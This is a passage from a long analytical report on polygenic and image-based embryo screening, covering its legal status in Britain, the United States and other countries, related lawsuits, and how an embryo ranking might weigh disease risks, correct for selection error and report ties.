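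A subsidy is also a poor answer to positional competition. If the government paid both families' $6,000 in the university example, taxpayers would spend $12,000 and neither child would have a better chance of the place. Public money would do more good if it paid for disease screening in families with a history of serious illness, who have the most to gain and can benefit without making other families worse off. Many of these families could never afford a $40,000 package. By the same reasoning, governments could leave height out of any subsidy. Intelligence is a harder case because the benefits to other people might justify subsidising screening for it, but nobody has yet measured those benefits.

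## What the law allows in different countries

Many governments already decide whether a clinic may offer polygenic screening, and their laws follow three broad patterns. Britain lists the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo and forbids testing for any other purpose. Germany and France ban embryo testing with narrow exceptions. The United States has no national law on which embryo a couple may choose, so any limits come from general rules on laboratories, medical devices and advertising.

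Britain and Germany both allow embryo testing only for certain purposes, but they apply this rule very differently. The British regulator, the HFEA, can keep adding diseases to its list of permitted conditions and has approved more than 2,000, whereas in Germany an ethics committee has to approve each couple's case.

### The British list

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up the HFEA, which licenses every fertility clinic in the country. Parliament last revised the Act in 2008. The rules on embryo testing, reproduced in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers for 20 May, permit five purposes:

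| Permitted purpose | Example | Approval needed beyond a testing licence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Finding an abnormality that may affect the embryo's capacity to result in a live birth | Counting chromosomes | None |
| (b) Where there is a particular risk of an abnormality, finding out whether the embryo has that one "or any other" | Huntington's disease | The condition must be on the HFEA's list |
| (c) Finding out the embryo's sex, where there is a particular risk of a serious disease that mainly affects one sex | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | The condition must be on the list |
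| (d) Finding a tissue match for a seriously ill brother or sister | A child who needs bone marrow | Case by case |
| (e) Finding out whose eggs or sperm made the embryo | A suspected laboratory mix-up | None |

Purpose (b) involves two tests of risk. There must be a "particular risk" that the embryo has the abnormality, and a "significant risk" that a person with the abnormality will become ill. A parent with the Huntington's variant passes it to half of his embryos on average, so each embryo is at particular risk of having it. Nearly everyone who inherits the variant eventually becomes ill, so the second risk is significant. The HFEA must also judge the illness serious, and it considers whether doctors can treat the illness.

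The Act also bars a clinic from preferring an embryo known to have an abnormality of this kind to one that isn't known to have it. The same rule covers donors. If deafness counts as a serious disability, a British clinic could not have preferred a donor because his deafness was genetic, even if the two Deaf women who wanted a deaf child had asked it to. The rule applies only to abnormalities the clinic knows about, and nobody has to test for them.

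### Why a polygenic score fits none of the purposes

The HFEA's board confirmed in September 2025 that polygenic screening is unlawful in the UK. Thompson, in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, argues that it fails the legal tests of both "particular risk" and "significant risk". A particular risk arises when patients or their relatives are known carriers of a serious heritable condition. He says the conditions that companies claim to predict would not meet the threshold for significant risk.

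This is convincing for a couple with no family history. It is less convincing when one partner has schizophrenia, because the couple's child has about an 8 per cent risk of developing it, and they could at least argue that their embryos are at particular risk. But the board's papers give another reason that applies to both couples. The Act permits a search for a "gene, chromosome or mitochondrion abnormality", and a polygenic score doesn't identify one. Many of the variants used to calculate the score are too common to be called abnormalities.

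Julia Chain, who chairs the HFEA, gave a weaker reason at a conference reported by BioNews. She said that polygenic screening assesses the likelihood of a condition instead of looking for its presence. Testing for BRCA variants also assesses likelihood, and the HFEA allows it.

Purpose (a) could never cover diabetes or intelligence. It might offer a way round the risk tests for a miscarriage score, since it requires no family history. Thompson accepts that polygenic scores may help researchers to understand miscarriage, but a score would still have to identify an abnormality to qualify.

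Thompson also cites the lack of evidence that the scores work. A reply, BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, objects that the Act doesn't require proof of benefit, and that clinics may count embryos' chromosomes despite years of argument over whether it helps. That is correct, but it doesn't make polygenic screening lawful. Evidence can't settle the legal question either way. If a large trial showed that screening halved the rate of type 1 diabetes in high-risk families, British clinics would still have to wait for Parliament to allow it.

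Under purpose (a), clinics can count the chromosomes in embryos from couples with no known risk. Ministers have sometimes oversimplified the law by leaving this out. Merron (2025), in *Genetics*, told Parliament that clinics can test embryos only where an abnormality carries a significant risk of serious illness or disability.

### The embryo data sent to America

Chromosome counting also makes the ban hard to enforce. The latest versions of the test often sequence the embryo's genome, so the laboratory has a file that an American company can score. Once Hickman's patients had obtained such files and asked for particular embryos, the HFEA had to say whether patients are entitled to the data and whether a clinic may act on the scores.

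The HFEA says that information a clinic can't lawfully use in treatment decisions is not the patient's personal data, so she has no right to see it. The reply in BioNews cites Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people access to their personal data, and notes that neither the courts nor the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, has given definitive guidance on embryos.

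The HFEA's reasoning is odd. A hospital may not refuse a patient treatment because of her religion, but a record of her religion is still her personal data. The HFEA would have a stronger argument if it said that British data law protects living individuals and that an embryo isn't one. But an embryo's genome shows some of the variants its parents carry, so part of the file is about them. A court could reasonably decide either way.

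The HFEA relies on licence condition T88 to restrict embryo transfer. According to Thompson, a clinic may not transfer an embryo if anyone has run a genetic test on it, or on cells taken from it, that the HFEA hasn't expressly authorised. He concludes that couples can't avoid the ban by having the analysis done abroad, and he warns clinicians who act on the results to expect regulatory action.

Read literally, T88 would go much further if scoring a file in New York counted as a test of the embryo. A couple who sent off data on all four of their embryos could not then have any of them transferred in Britain, even if the clinic chose the order at random. In its public statements, the HFEA objects only to selecting embryos by the results. If scoring a file isn't a test of the embryo, because the company never handles the embryo's cells, T88 doesn't apply, and the HFEA has to rely on its broader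 claim that clinics may select embryos only on information from permitted tests. No court appears to have decided which reading is right.

Enforcement is harder still. A patient can ask for a particular embryo without saying why, as BioNews points out, and Thompson told the *Guardian* that nothing stops a British couple from seeking the test, or even treatment, overseas. The HFEA also cannot issue fines. In its briefing *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA explains that suspending or removing a licence could close a clinic and disrupt its other patients' treatment, which is a heavy penalty for transferring one embryo. The HFEA took no enforcement action in 2025.

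The HFEA says it will consider a different approach, in which clinics' contracts with testing companies would state that patients have no automatic right to the raw data. This looks more promising because it would restrict access to the data rather than try to control patients' unstated reasons. But if patients have a statutory right to the data, a contract between a clinic and a laboratory can't take it away.

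### Consent to 2,000 tests

The words "or any other" in purpose (b) raise a separate problem because they let the HFEA permit tests for conditions that don't run in the family. If a couple at risk of having a child with cystic fibrosis has their embryos tested for it, the HFEA may let the clinic look for other approved conditions too. The board first allowed this in January 2016, when the list had 438 conditions. It now has over 2,000, and a laboratory that sequences the whole genome can look for many of them at once.

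On 20 May 2026 the staff asked the board to decide whether to allow any additional conditions. Allowing none would avoid screening embryos for everything on the list, reduce the number of embryos that couples discard unnecessarily, and treat couples equally. Allowing some would let couples find out about other serious diseases and prepare for them. The staff also thought that allowing some might look friendlier to innovation.

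The staff ruled out testing for the whole list, partly because nobody could give informed consent to it. They believe a counsellor would have to explain each condition and its implications. At five minutes each, explaining 2,000 conditions would take about 167 hours. They suggested having a separate tick box for every additional condition, or limiting testing to conditions related to the one in the family.

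Consent may not have to work this way. A counsellor could ask a couple about a dozen groups of conditions, sorted by severity, age of onset and treatment, then explain in detail only the conditions that the laboratory found. Couples would understand less beforehand, but the counselling would focus on the diseases they had to decide about. The staff's other objection is harder to avoid. The Act requires each additional condition to pose a significant risk to the embryo in question, so it doesn't permit a general search.

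According to the minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) papers for 1 July, the board chose to allow some additional conditions in principle, provided that members could see the guidance before clinics did. Members thought that allowing none would be too restrictive. One member said that clinics shouldn't look for a condition unless a parent carried the faulty gene, which would remove most of the freedom the board had granted. The board also asked staff to consult the National Screening Committee about which conditions to include.

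The draft guidance will require clinics to record their reason for testing each additional condition and, under purpose (a), for looking for anything smaller than a whole missing or extra chromosome. A clinic that finds a disease by accident may report it only if the finding meets a permitted purpose. The board withdrew a blanket approval for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)" because some of the rearrangements it covered might not be serious enough. It also agreed to publish a clear statement on polygenic screening and embryo data. Three members will sign off the guidance after the whole board comments, and staff aimed to report back in September 2026.

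Expert reviewers are checking whether all 2,000 conditions still qualify. A disease that was untreatable when the HFEA approved it may now have a good treatment, so the list could shrink. The HFEA promised in 2013 to review the list every five years, but it last finished a review in 2017.

None of this permits polygenic scores, but it makes the law less fair, because a couple with one faulty gene in the family can learn about several other diseases, while a couple without one can't. The board discussed this inequity, which only Parliament can remove.

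Parliament isn't about to reform the Act. Baroness Deech, who once chaired the HFEA, asked the government for a select committee and a draft bill in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Baroness Blake replied for the government that there was no time for reform in the current session, though ministers were considering their options. The HFEA's own proposals, which cover patient protection, online clinics and the power to fine, would not legalise polygenic screening. However, the power to fine would give the HFEA a penalty it could realistically use against a clinic that ignored T88.

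### What American agencies can do

No American agency has to approve the purpose of an embryo test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed Embryo Predict, which reads embryo photographs, as a medical device. Polygenic scores mostly avoid this review because companies offer them as laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have brought such tests under its control, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Laboratories must still meet federal standards, but these mainly cover how accurately they measure DNA, not whether their scores predict disease.

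A company can sell a prediction of a future child's intelligence without FDA examination, which is rather strange given that the FDA examined a program that isn't claimed to improve pregnancy rates.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including false claims about accuracy, but its power to win money has weakened. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the commission can't decide false-advertising cases through its own internal process. That process was its main remaining way to get monetary relief. The FTC can still ask a court to stop an advertisement, but a company that expects only an order to stop has less reason to be careful about its claims. The advertising industry's own watchdog, which found against Nucleus in September, can't legally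 force companies to comply, but it can refer them to the FTC.

No US state appears to have banned polygenic screening itself, but states license doctors and can regulate laboratories. New York, for example, requires a state permit for laboratories that test samples collected there. Louisiana forbids the intentional destruction of a viable IVF embryo, so couples there may rank their embryos but may not discard viable ones that rank low.

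ASRM's professional guidance is that clinics should not offer polygenic screening, but ASRM can't fine a clinic or take away a doctor's licence. A court in a malpractice case may still treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful doctor would do. ASRM has little influence over a company that sells directly to patients and scores data from a test that their clinic ordered for another reason.

### Lawsuits over embryo tests

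American patients have sued several testing companies over tests that count chromosomes, not over polygenic scores. Berger Montague, a law firm that represents patients, lists suits against CooperGenomics, Reproductive Genetic Innovations, Progenesis and Natera. *IVF Patients Say Natera Profited Off Ineffective Embryo Tests* (Curley, 2026) reports a further proposed class action against Natera in June. In *Anderson et al. v. Genomic Prediction, Inc. et al*, filed in March 2026, three women seek to recover their economic losses from what they call false advertising of the company's chromosome test.

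Judges have reached different results in the early stages of lawsuits over embryo testing. In February, an Illinois federal court allowed fraud, warranty and state consumer-protection claims against Reproductive Genetic Innovations to proceed, without deciding whether they were true (Bloomberg Tax, *Fertility Patient Advances Bulk of Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit*, 2026). In June, a Colorado federal judge dismissed a similar suit against a chain of clinics because none of the patients had said that her own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy (Capriel, *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*, 2026).

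The women in what appears to be the same Colorado case have asked the judge to reconsider the dismissal, arguing that the ruling sets a burden "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy" (Mealey's, *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests*, 2026). They have a point, because a patient can't usually find out whether an embryo she discarded was normal.

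The Colorado rule would be even harder on buyers of polygenic scores. A couple told that their child has a 14 per cent risk of diabetes can't prove the figure wrong by pointing to whether he develops the disease. They would do better to argue that they overpaid for a product that nobody could honestly describe as accurate, because that claim doesn't depend on what happens to their child. *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*, by the law firm Migliaccio & Rathod, invites claims that the two companies overstated their accuracy, but it is not a lawsuit. No court appears to have ruled on an advertising claim about polygenic embryo scores.

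### Five other countries

Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes genetic testing of an embryo a crime, except when the parents' genes create a high risk of a serious hereditary disease or when the test is for serious damage likely to end in miscarriage or stillbirth. It also forbids doctors to fertilise more eggs than they intend to transfer in one cycle, though doctors interpret this somewhat flexibly. Even if Germany allowed polygenic scores, this rule would make them less useful, because a couple choosing between two embryos can expect only about half the gain of a couple choosing among five.

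France's Public Health Code allows embryo testing only if a couple has a high probability of having a child with a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease. Doctors must already have identified the responsible abnormality in a parent or, in some cases, a close ancestor. Clinics may not test for anything else, so they can't offer routine chromosome counting.

Israel regulates embryo testing largely through Ministry of Health rules rather than a statute. British law bans sex selection for non-medical reasons, but a 2005 Israeli ministry circular lets a committee approve it in exceptional cases, usually when a couple already has four children of one sex and none of the other.

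Under technical standards that China's Ministry of Health issued in 2003, embryo testing is meant for single-gene, chromosomal and sex-linked diseases and for couples with a high risk of having an affected child. Clinics may not select a child's sex without a medical reason.

Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council has national ethical guidelines that allow testing to improve the chance of a live birth or to avoid conditions that would severely limit the person's quality of life. The guidelines resemble ASRM's opinion in form but have much more force, because clinics must follow them to keep their accreditation. Some states add their own laws.

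Each of these regimes restricts the objective that a genetic ranking may pursue:

| Country | What a genetic ranking may pursue |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A live birth; avoiding approved serious conditions |
| Germany | Avoiding a serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth |
| France | Avoiding one serious, incurable disease already identified in the family |
| Israel | Mainly avoiding serious disease; a child's sex with special approval |
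| China | Avoiding serious genetic disease |
| Australia | A live birth; avoiding conditions that severely limit quality of life |
| United States | Whatever the couple want, if the seller describes the product truthfully |

Outside the United States, these rules determine which facts may be used in the ranking but give little guidance on how to weigh them. If a British couple learn that two embryos have different diseases, both approved for testing, the Act doesn't specify which disease is worse. American law lets the buyer and seller decide which facts to use and how to weigh them, and mainly regulates what the seller claims about the result.

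### Image software as a medical device

Most of these limits don't apply to image-based ranking, because it is used to achieve a pregnancy and doesn't involve reading DNA. Britain's licence condition T91 expressly lets clinics use non-invasive procedures to select embryos for viability, as long as they don't look for specific genetic abnormalities without permission. The Act also forbids any practice "designed to secure" a child of a particular sex. A program that favoured boys by accident would probably not break that rule, since nobody designed it to do so. This would be less clear if the developer learned of the bias and left it in place.

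Medical-device law governs the software itself. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers products that support conception, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale. Britain has its own device regulations, but the HFEA's scientific committee noted in February 2026 that not all AI tools count as medical devices. The committee was concerned about large language models, which a clinic might use to summarise a patient's records or suggest a treatment.

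Under the EU's AI Act, embryo-ranking software will usually count as high-risk, because the Act puts AI in that category if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a device. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, use suitable and representative training data, keep records and let a person oversee the system. These duties don't apply yet. The Act was originally due to apply them to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

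The EU's AI Act may not cover polygenic scores for intelligence. Intelligence isn't a medical condition, so a product that predicts only IQ may not be a medical device, and embryo selection isn't on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. A company could also argue that a polygenic score is too simple to count as AI because it is a fixed weighted sum. If the Act doesn't cover these scores, European law would regulate them less closely than software that ranks embryos by their chance of producing a pregnancy.

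### Whether national limits survive a file transfer

A couple who can afford IVF in the United States can avoid all these laws by travelling there. Sending the embryo's DNA data abroad is much cheaper, but it works only if a clinic has already taken cells from the embryo and read their DNA. British clinics do this for many couples with no family history of disease, because purpose (a) allows it. French clinics don't, so most French couples have no data to send. A limit on biopsies is therefore harder to evade online than a limit on how clinics use the results, but it also denies couples the chromosome test, which some have good reason to want.

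Some countries also regulate the transfer itself. France can fine people who order a genetic test on themselves or someone else outside the legal framework, though it's unclear whether an embryo counts as another person. China restricts the supply of genetic data to foreign organisations, but other rules govern clinical care. The EU's regulation on laboratory diagnostics applies to commercial services offered online to people in the EU, so an American company that scored a German couple's embryos for diabetes risk might have to comply. A German regulator would have trouble enforcing this against a company with no office in Europe.

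The British ban still stops licensed clinics from advertising polygenic screening, recommending it or including it in the standard report, so couples have to seek it out and pay for it themselves. That probably keeps the numbers low, although nobody has counted the couples who do it. The ban does much less to stop determined couples, who can obtain the scores and choose an embryo without mentioning them. Their embryologist will then act on a ranking that she hasn't seen and couldn't lawfully discuss with them.

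## What an aligned ranking should optimise

A lawful ranking based on accurate scores can still put a couple's embryos in an order the couple would reject if they understood how the software had reached it. Someone has to choose what the software maximises. The five main candidates are the chance of pregnancy at the next transfer, a weighted health index, a score built from the parents' own weights, the child's expected well-being, and any of these with limits that protect other people.

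### Two embryos and a disputed weight

Suppose a couple have two embryos with these predictions:

| | Risk of heart disease | Risk of schizophrenia | Chance of implanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo A | 20% | 1.0% | 45% |
| Embryo B | 26% | 0.6% | 55% |

Ranked by the chance of pregnancy, B comes first. Ranking them by health is harder, because A has the lower risk of heart disease and B the lower risk of schizophrenia. If a case of schizophrenia is *w* times as bad as a case of heart disease, the expected harm for each embryo is

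$$H_A = 20 + 1.0\,w, \qquad H_B = 26 + 0.6\,w$$

If *w* is 10, A's total is 30 and B's is 32, so A ranks first with the lower total. If *w* is 20, A's total is 40 and B's is 38, so B ranks first. The order changes when *w* is 15, where both totals are 35.

Medical statistics don't determine what *w* should be. Orchid's *A Reference for Disease Impact* lists the years of life typically lost to each disease on the company's reports: 14.5 for schizophrenia and 8.4 for coronary artery disease. The ratio of those figures gives a *w* of only 1.7. But schizophrenia typically begins at about 25 and coronary artery disease at about 68, so counting years of illness as well as years of life lost would raise *w*.

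| What counts as harm | *w* | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost | 1.7 | A |
| Years of life lost, plus years lived with the disease | 4.4 | A |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 9 | A |
| The same, if medicine halves the harm of heart disease by then | 18 | B |

The figures in the last three rows depend on assuming a normal lifespan of 80 years and counting a year with schizophrenia as 60 per cent lost and a year with heart disease as 10 per cent lost. The last row is the least certain because treatment for schizophrenia may improve too, though researchers will have about forty more years to improve treatment for heart disease before this child is likely to need it.

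### Pregnancy at the next transfer

Most infertile couples come to a clinic to have a baby, so they and their doctors have good reason to rank embryos by the chance of pregnancy. Clinics already have the data for this, though products differ in what they predict. Mrugacz, Mospinek and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice*, list one program that estimates the chances of implantation and live birth and another that estimates only the chance of clinical pregnancy. They warn that researchers often use implantation to measure success, although some pregnancies miscarry after implantation.

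Ranking embryos by their chance of producing a pregnancy leaves out the child's later health, and could even make it slightly worse. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) raises the possibility that embryos with a trait such as a higher risk of cancer are also more likely to implant. Software trained on pregnancy outcomes would then select for cancer risk without anyone knowing. The paper offers no evidence of such a link, and points out that embryologists might already be making the same mistake.

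For the couple with embryos A and B, pregnancy and health conflict less if they are willing to transfer both embryos. If they stop after one baby and every implantation leads to a birth, their chance of a baby is about 75 per cent in either order. They need 1.55 transfers on average if they start with A, and 1.45 if they start with B. The order affects which child they have only if both embryos would have implanted, which is true of about a third of the couples who have a baby. Starting with A therefore lowers the child's average risk of heart disease by about 2 percentage points, rather than the full 6-point difference between the embryos, and requires one extra transfer for every ten couples. Many couples would accept that. A woman who can face only one more transfer probably wouldn't, because her chance of a child would be 45 per cent with A and 55 per cent with B.

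### How a company's health index sets its weights

Genomic Prediction has published the formula behind its health index. Widen, Lello and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic Health Index, General Health, and Pleiotropy*, define it as

$$I = \sum_{d} l_d\,(\rho_d - r_d)$$

For each disease *d*, *r*<sub>d</sub> is the embryo's predicted lifetime risk, *ρ*<sub>d</sub> is the risk in the general population, and *l*<sub>d</sub> is the years of life lost to the disease. A higher index means better predicted health. The population risk is the same for every embryo, so it doesn't affect the ranking. With Orchid's figures for years lost, embryo A would score about 0.45 years higher than B.

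The weights *l*<sub>d</sub> come from medical studies, and Widen and colleagues averaged the estimates when there was more than one study. An earlier version of the index, in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, used the same formula for 11 conditions. That paper defines the weights as effects on life expectancy, which leaves out the quality of those years, although it calls them "quality-adjusted". Widen and colleagues used disability-adjusted life years to measure how well the index had worked, but not to choose anyone.

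Company scientists and some clinicians defend such an index as a practical necessity. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, a 2021 paper on the same company's score, argues that doctors, counsellors and patients all need a single number and a proposed order. The index also does roughly what its designers intended. Widen and colleagues sorted unrelated British adults into random groups of five and picked the person with the highest index in each group. Those picked had significantly lower rates of 15 of the 20 diseases, and no disease was significantly more common among them. The gain was about 3 disability-adjusted life years. Among siblings it would be nearer 2, even if the scores were just as accurate within families, and failed transfers would reduce it further.

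The index's weights are harder to defend than its arithmetic. The index gives no weight to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely kills. Orchid's reference gives no figure for years lost to coeliac disease, endometriosis or inflammatory bowel disease, so an index built only from those figures would ignore them, though they can cause decades of pain or inconvenience. Widen and colleagues describe their choice of diseases as "partly idiosyncratic", because it depended on which scores happened to work well. ASRM warns that this creates a hierarchy of diseases in which only those on the panel matter.

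Adding up the years lost also counts some harm twice. By Orchid's figures, a man would lose 7.3 years to severe obesity, 6.0 to type 2 diabetes and 8.4 to coronary disease, or 21.7 in total. But obesity shortens life partly by causing the other two, so the true loss is presumably smaller. Widen and colleagues excluded heart attacks when they measured the results because heart attacks and coronary disease overlap almost completely in their data. But both conditions appear to have stayed in the index used for selection, which would give heart disease extra weight in the ranking.

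### The parents' own weights

Someone who starts from reproductive liberty will want the couple to set the weights. Orchid comes close to this. It reports an absolute risk for each disease, supplies the table of ages and years lost, and lets couples decide how to combine them.

*My Family's Embryo Selection Process*, written by a mother who used Herasight, describes how one couple ranked their embryos. They had eight with normal chromosomes after two egg collections, which cost about $26,000 before any sequencing or scoring. They made a spreadsheet with a row for each embryo and a column for each trait, and each partner gave every trait a weight. They argued about the weights that were far apart. Usually one knew something about a disease that the other didn't, and they quickly agreed. When they disagreed about values, each kept their own weight. They then rescaled both sets of weights to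 the same total, averaged them, and gave the clinic the resulting ranking.

They disagreed most about IQ, which accounted for 13 per cent of the possible variation in her scores and 5 per cent in his. The embryo that came first was least likely of the eight to develop diabetes, but two others had higher predicted IQs and its schizophrenia risk was only about average for the batch. No single trait explains the choice, and she thinks that is right.

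This is probably the best that well-informed parents can do, but averaging can produce a ranking that neither partner supports. If one parent of embryos A and B gives schizophrenia a weight of 10 and the other gives it 20, the average is 15 and the embryos tie, although each parent had a clear favourite. Parents also can't weigh conditions that the company doesn't predict. This couple cared a lot about depression, but Herasight didn't offer a score for it by default because the prediction was too poor. And few couples are this careful. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a parent who picks an embryo for its eye colour without looking at the cancer column. The child would have good reason to wish for different weights, even though the parent chose them.

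### The child's well-being and other people's

Savulescu and Kahane would rank embryos by the child's expected well-being, although this compares possible children and improves no particular child's life. This would require genetic scores that predict which of two siblings will have the better life, and long-term records of how siblings' lives went. Afnan and colleagues, who include Savulescu, want trials of embryo software to follow the children's well-being for decades, and no company has such data.

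Without it, a well-being score would mostly be a disease index. It might give schizophrenia more weight, since an illness that starts at 25 can affect work, friendships and marriage in a way that a heart attack at 68 doesn't. But people also disagree about what makes a life go well, and parents can have respectable reasons for valuing a trait that aren't about the child's own well-being. The mother in the spreadsheet account, for example, valued intelligence partly because a capable child could do more for other people.

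The fifth objective adds limits to any of the other four. People who worry about competition over height, or about a skewed sex ratio, could defend limits as protecting everyone else. Setting them requires figures pooled from many clinics, because no single clinic can see the total effect. The main difficulty is that a limit burdens only the couple, whose own choice has almost no effect on anyone else.

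Some limits take away very little that a couple wants. Widen and colleagues calculated a version of their index that removes its tendency to favour one sex. Suppose embryo A is female and embryo B is male, and each has the average heart disease risk for this couple's children of its sex, 20 per cent for daughters and 26 per cent for sons. Without the adjustment, A's lower heart disease risk can put it first. The adjustment removes that difference, so if B's schizophrenia risk is still lower than A's after the same adjustment, B ranks first however small the weight on schizophrenia. A couple who don't want to choose their child's sex should prefer the adjusted ranking, which also protects the sex ratio.

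### Why the top embryo tends to disappoint

Whatever the ranking optimises, the embryo with the highest score probably owes some of its position to luck. Suppose five embryos differ in true expected health by a standard deviation of one year, and the estimates contain random errors that average zero and have the same standard deviation. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.64 years above the mean, but that embryo's true expected health will be only about 0.82 years above it, because an embryo is more likely to rank first if its health has been overestimated.

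Statisticians correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the mean:

$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + k\,(y - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here *y* is the embryo's raw estimate, *μ* is the average for this couple's embryos, *τ* is the standard deviation of the true differences and *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, *k* is one half, so the 1.64 years shrink to the correct 0.82. *μ* has to be the couple's own average, because shrinking towards the national average would hide the raised risk in a family where many people have had the disease.

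If *k* is the same for every embryo, shrinking the estimates lowers the predicted gain but doesn't change the order. It can change the order when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, if the laboratory read one embryo's DNA poorly, its estimate of 2.0 years above average might have a *k* of 0.4 and shrink to 0.8. An embryo with a clearer reading, an estimate of 1.5 years and a *k* of 0.7 would shrink to 1.05 and rank higher.

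The same thing happens between diseases. Suppose the heart disease score has its full claimed effect among siblings, but the schizophrenia score has only half. The two embryos' schizophrenia risks then move from 1.0 and 0.6 per cent to about 0.9 and 0.7. The order now flips at a weight of 30 instead of 15, so a couple who think schizophrenia is 20 times as bad as heart disease should choose A. An index that treated both scores as equally reliable would wrongly rank B first for them.

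A carefully fitted score already allows for the genes it misses, because regression predicts only the part of the trait that the score can explain. The extra correction is for errors absent from the training data, such as misread embryo DNA or effects measured in unrelated people rather than siblings. Couples face a similar problem when they choose a company. If several companies estimate the benefits of their own screening with some error, the one that advertises the largest gain has probably overestimated the most.

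### When a proxy is pushed hard

Stricter selection still helps when the proxy has only ordinary random error. The best of a thousand embryos in the example above would look 4.6 years better than average but actually be 2.3 years better. Both the real gain and the shortfall from the prediction grow as selection gets stricter. The problem is worse when extreme scores on the proxy no longer predict the goal.

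A lower body mass index (BMI), for example, is healthier for most people, but doctors class an adult below 18.5 as underweight. A slim couple's children might average 21. If a BMI score predicts differences between siblings about as well as Herasight's intelligence score does, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos would bring the expected BMI down to about 19.5, which is still healthy. Choosing the lowest of a thousand would bring it down to about 17. The score would have predicted BMI correctly both times, but choosing the lowest BMI would have made the second child less healthy.

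Clinics have already had this problem with pregnancy rates. A clinic can raise its rate per transfer by putting two embryos in the womb at once, but this also leads to more twins and premature births.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) finds a version of the same effect in language models, which developers train to produce answers that people rate highly. Gans shows that if the ratings are a poor guide to true quality, the training can amplify the error. Couples with four embryos have some protection, because having so few to choose from limits how strongly they can select on any proxy. That protection would largely disappear if laboratories learned to make eggs from skin or blood cells, since couples could then choose among many more embryos.

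### Separating prediction from weighting

Gans mainly examines where in a system the user's preferences belong. Developers can build them into training by penalising some errors more than others, or they can apply them after training the software to give accurate probabilities.

Suppose embryos fall into two groups, with a 2 per cent and a 6 per cent risk of some disease. Training software only for accuracy rewards it for keeping the groups apart. Weighted training has conflicting effects, because the usual safeguards against overfitting push all predictions towards the middle and don't scale with the weights. If both groups end up with nearly the same score, no later choice of weights can separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions on how training responds to the weights, producing accurate probabilities and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as weighted training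 for every user. These conditions don't always hold, and Gans says developers have to check them case by case for some common ways of setting the weights.

The health index already has the right structure, because Widen and colleagues predict each risk and then multiply it by a weight. A couple could replace the company's weights with their own in a few minutes, but only if the company gives them the separate risks as well as the total. Image software is further from this ideal because a typical program has a single output. Developers could train it to predict implantation, miscarriage and live birth separately, so that a woman with one embryo transfer left and a woman with ten frozen embryos could weigh the same predictions differently.

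### Ties, and differences too small to matter

Sorting always produces an order, even when the scores barely differ. In *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vote that splits 51 to 49, where removing a single voter could reverse the result. They propose methods that return a set of possible winners, or several possible orders, when the scores are close. The user sets a tolerance, and a candidate joins the set if a change in the scores smaller than the tolerance could put it clearly in first place. With two embryos, the method reports a tie when the gap is less than about 70 per cent of the tolerance. Liang and colleagues also prove that no method with the same stability guarantee names a single winner more often.

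The guarantee covers only the loss of one data point, which is too small a change to be useful for polygenic scores, because removing one volunteer from a database of 400,000 would change almost nothing. A company would have to base the tolerance on the likely error in its predictions. Ties would then be common, since even a moderate improvement in a score would displace the top embryo of five almost half the time. For image software, developers could train several copies of the network and report a tie whenever the copies rank different embryos first.

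A difference can also be real but too small to matter. If a company is sure that one embryo has two weeks more of expected healthy life than another, it should report the difference but not rank them. The couple could choose a cut-off beforehand, and when the difference falls below it, the clinic could transfer whichever embryo is more likely to implant. Fewer couples would then go through a failed transfer for the sake of a trivial gain. Many reports would also look disappointing, which may be why companies don't advertise this approach.

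### Audits, and who pays for the ranking

Afnan and colleagues want embryo software to be "value-flexible", meaning that clinicians and patients know what drives a recommendation and can adjust it to the patient's values. They argue that models people can understand can be as accurate as black boxes. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*, are less sure, because more complex models may perform better. They add that embryologists may have a duty to defer to a program that reliably outperforms them, in which case their power to overrule it would mean little.

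An audit would help in either case, because it tests what a ranking selects for without requiring anyone to understand how. In a limited audit, Widen and colleagues compared their index with 11 diseases it didn't include. They found almost no relation, except that people with a higher index were less likely to have a few of the diseases. Men with a history of alcohol addiction had a slightly higher index than other men, but not after the usual correction for running several tests. An outside auditor could check image software for a bias towards boys, and could use clinics' films and DNA data from the same embryos to see whether those with the best image scores have higher polygenic risks of cancer. That would test the worry that Afnan and colleagues raised, without waiting for the children to grow up.

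The seller's interests are harder to audit. A company that charges per embryo earns more when couples make more embryos, and every company benefits if the differences on its report look large. Much of the published evidence for these indices also comes from people with ties to the sellers. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* notes this about the Genomic Prediction index. A ranking's contents can also depend on the price. Herasight leaves the IQ score out of its cheaper package, which one commenter on *the practical guide to superbabies 3* calls a red flag.

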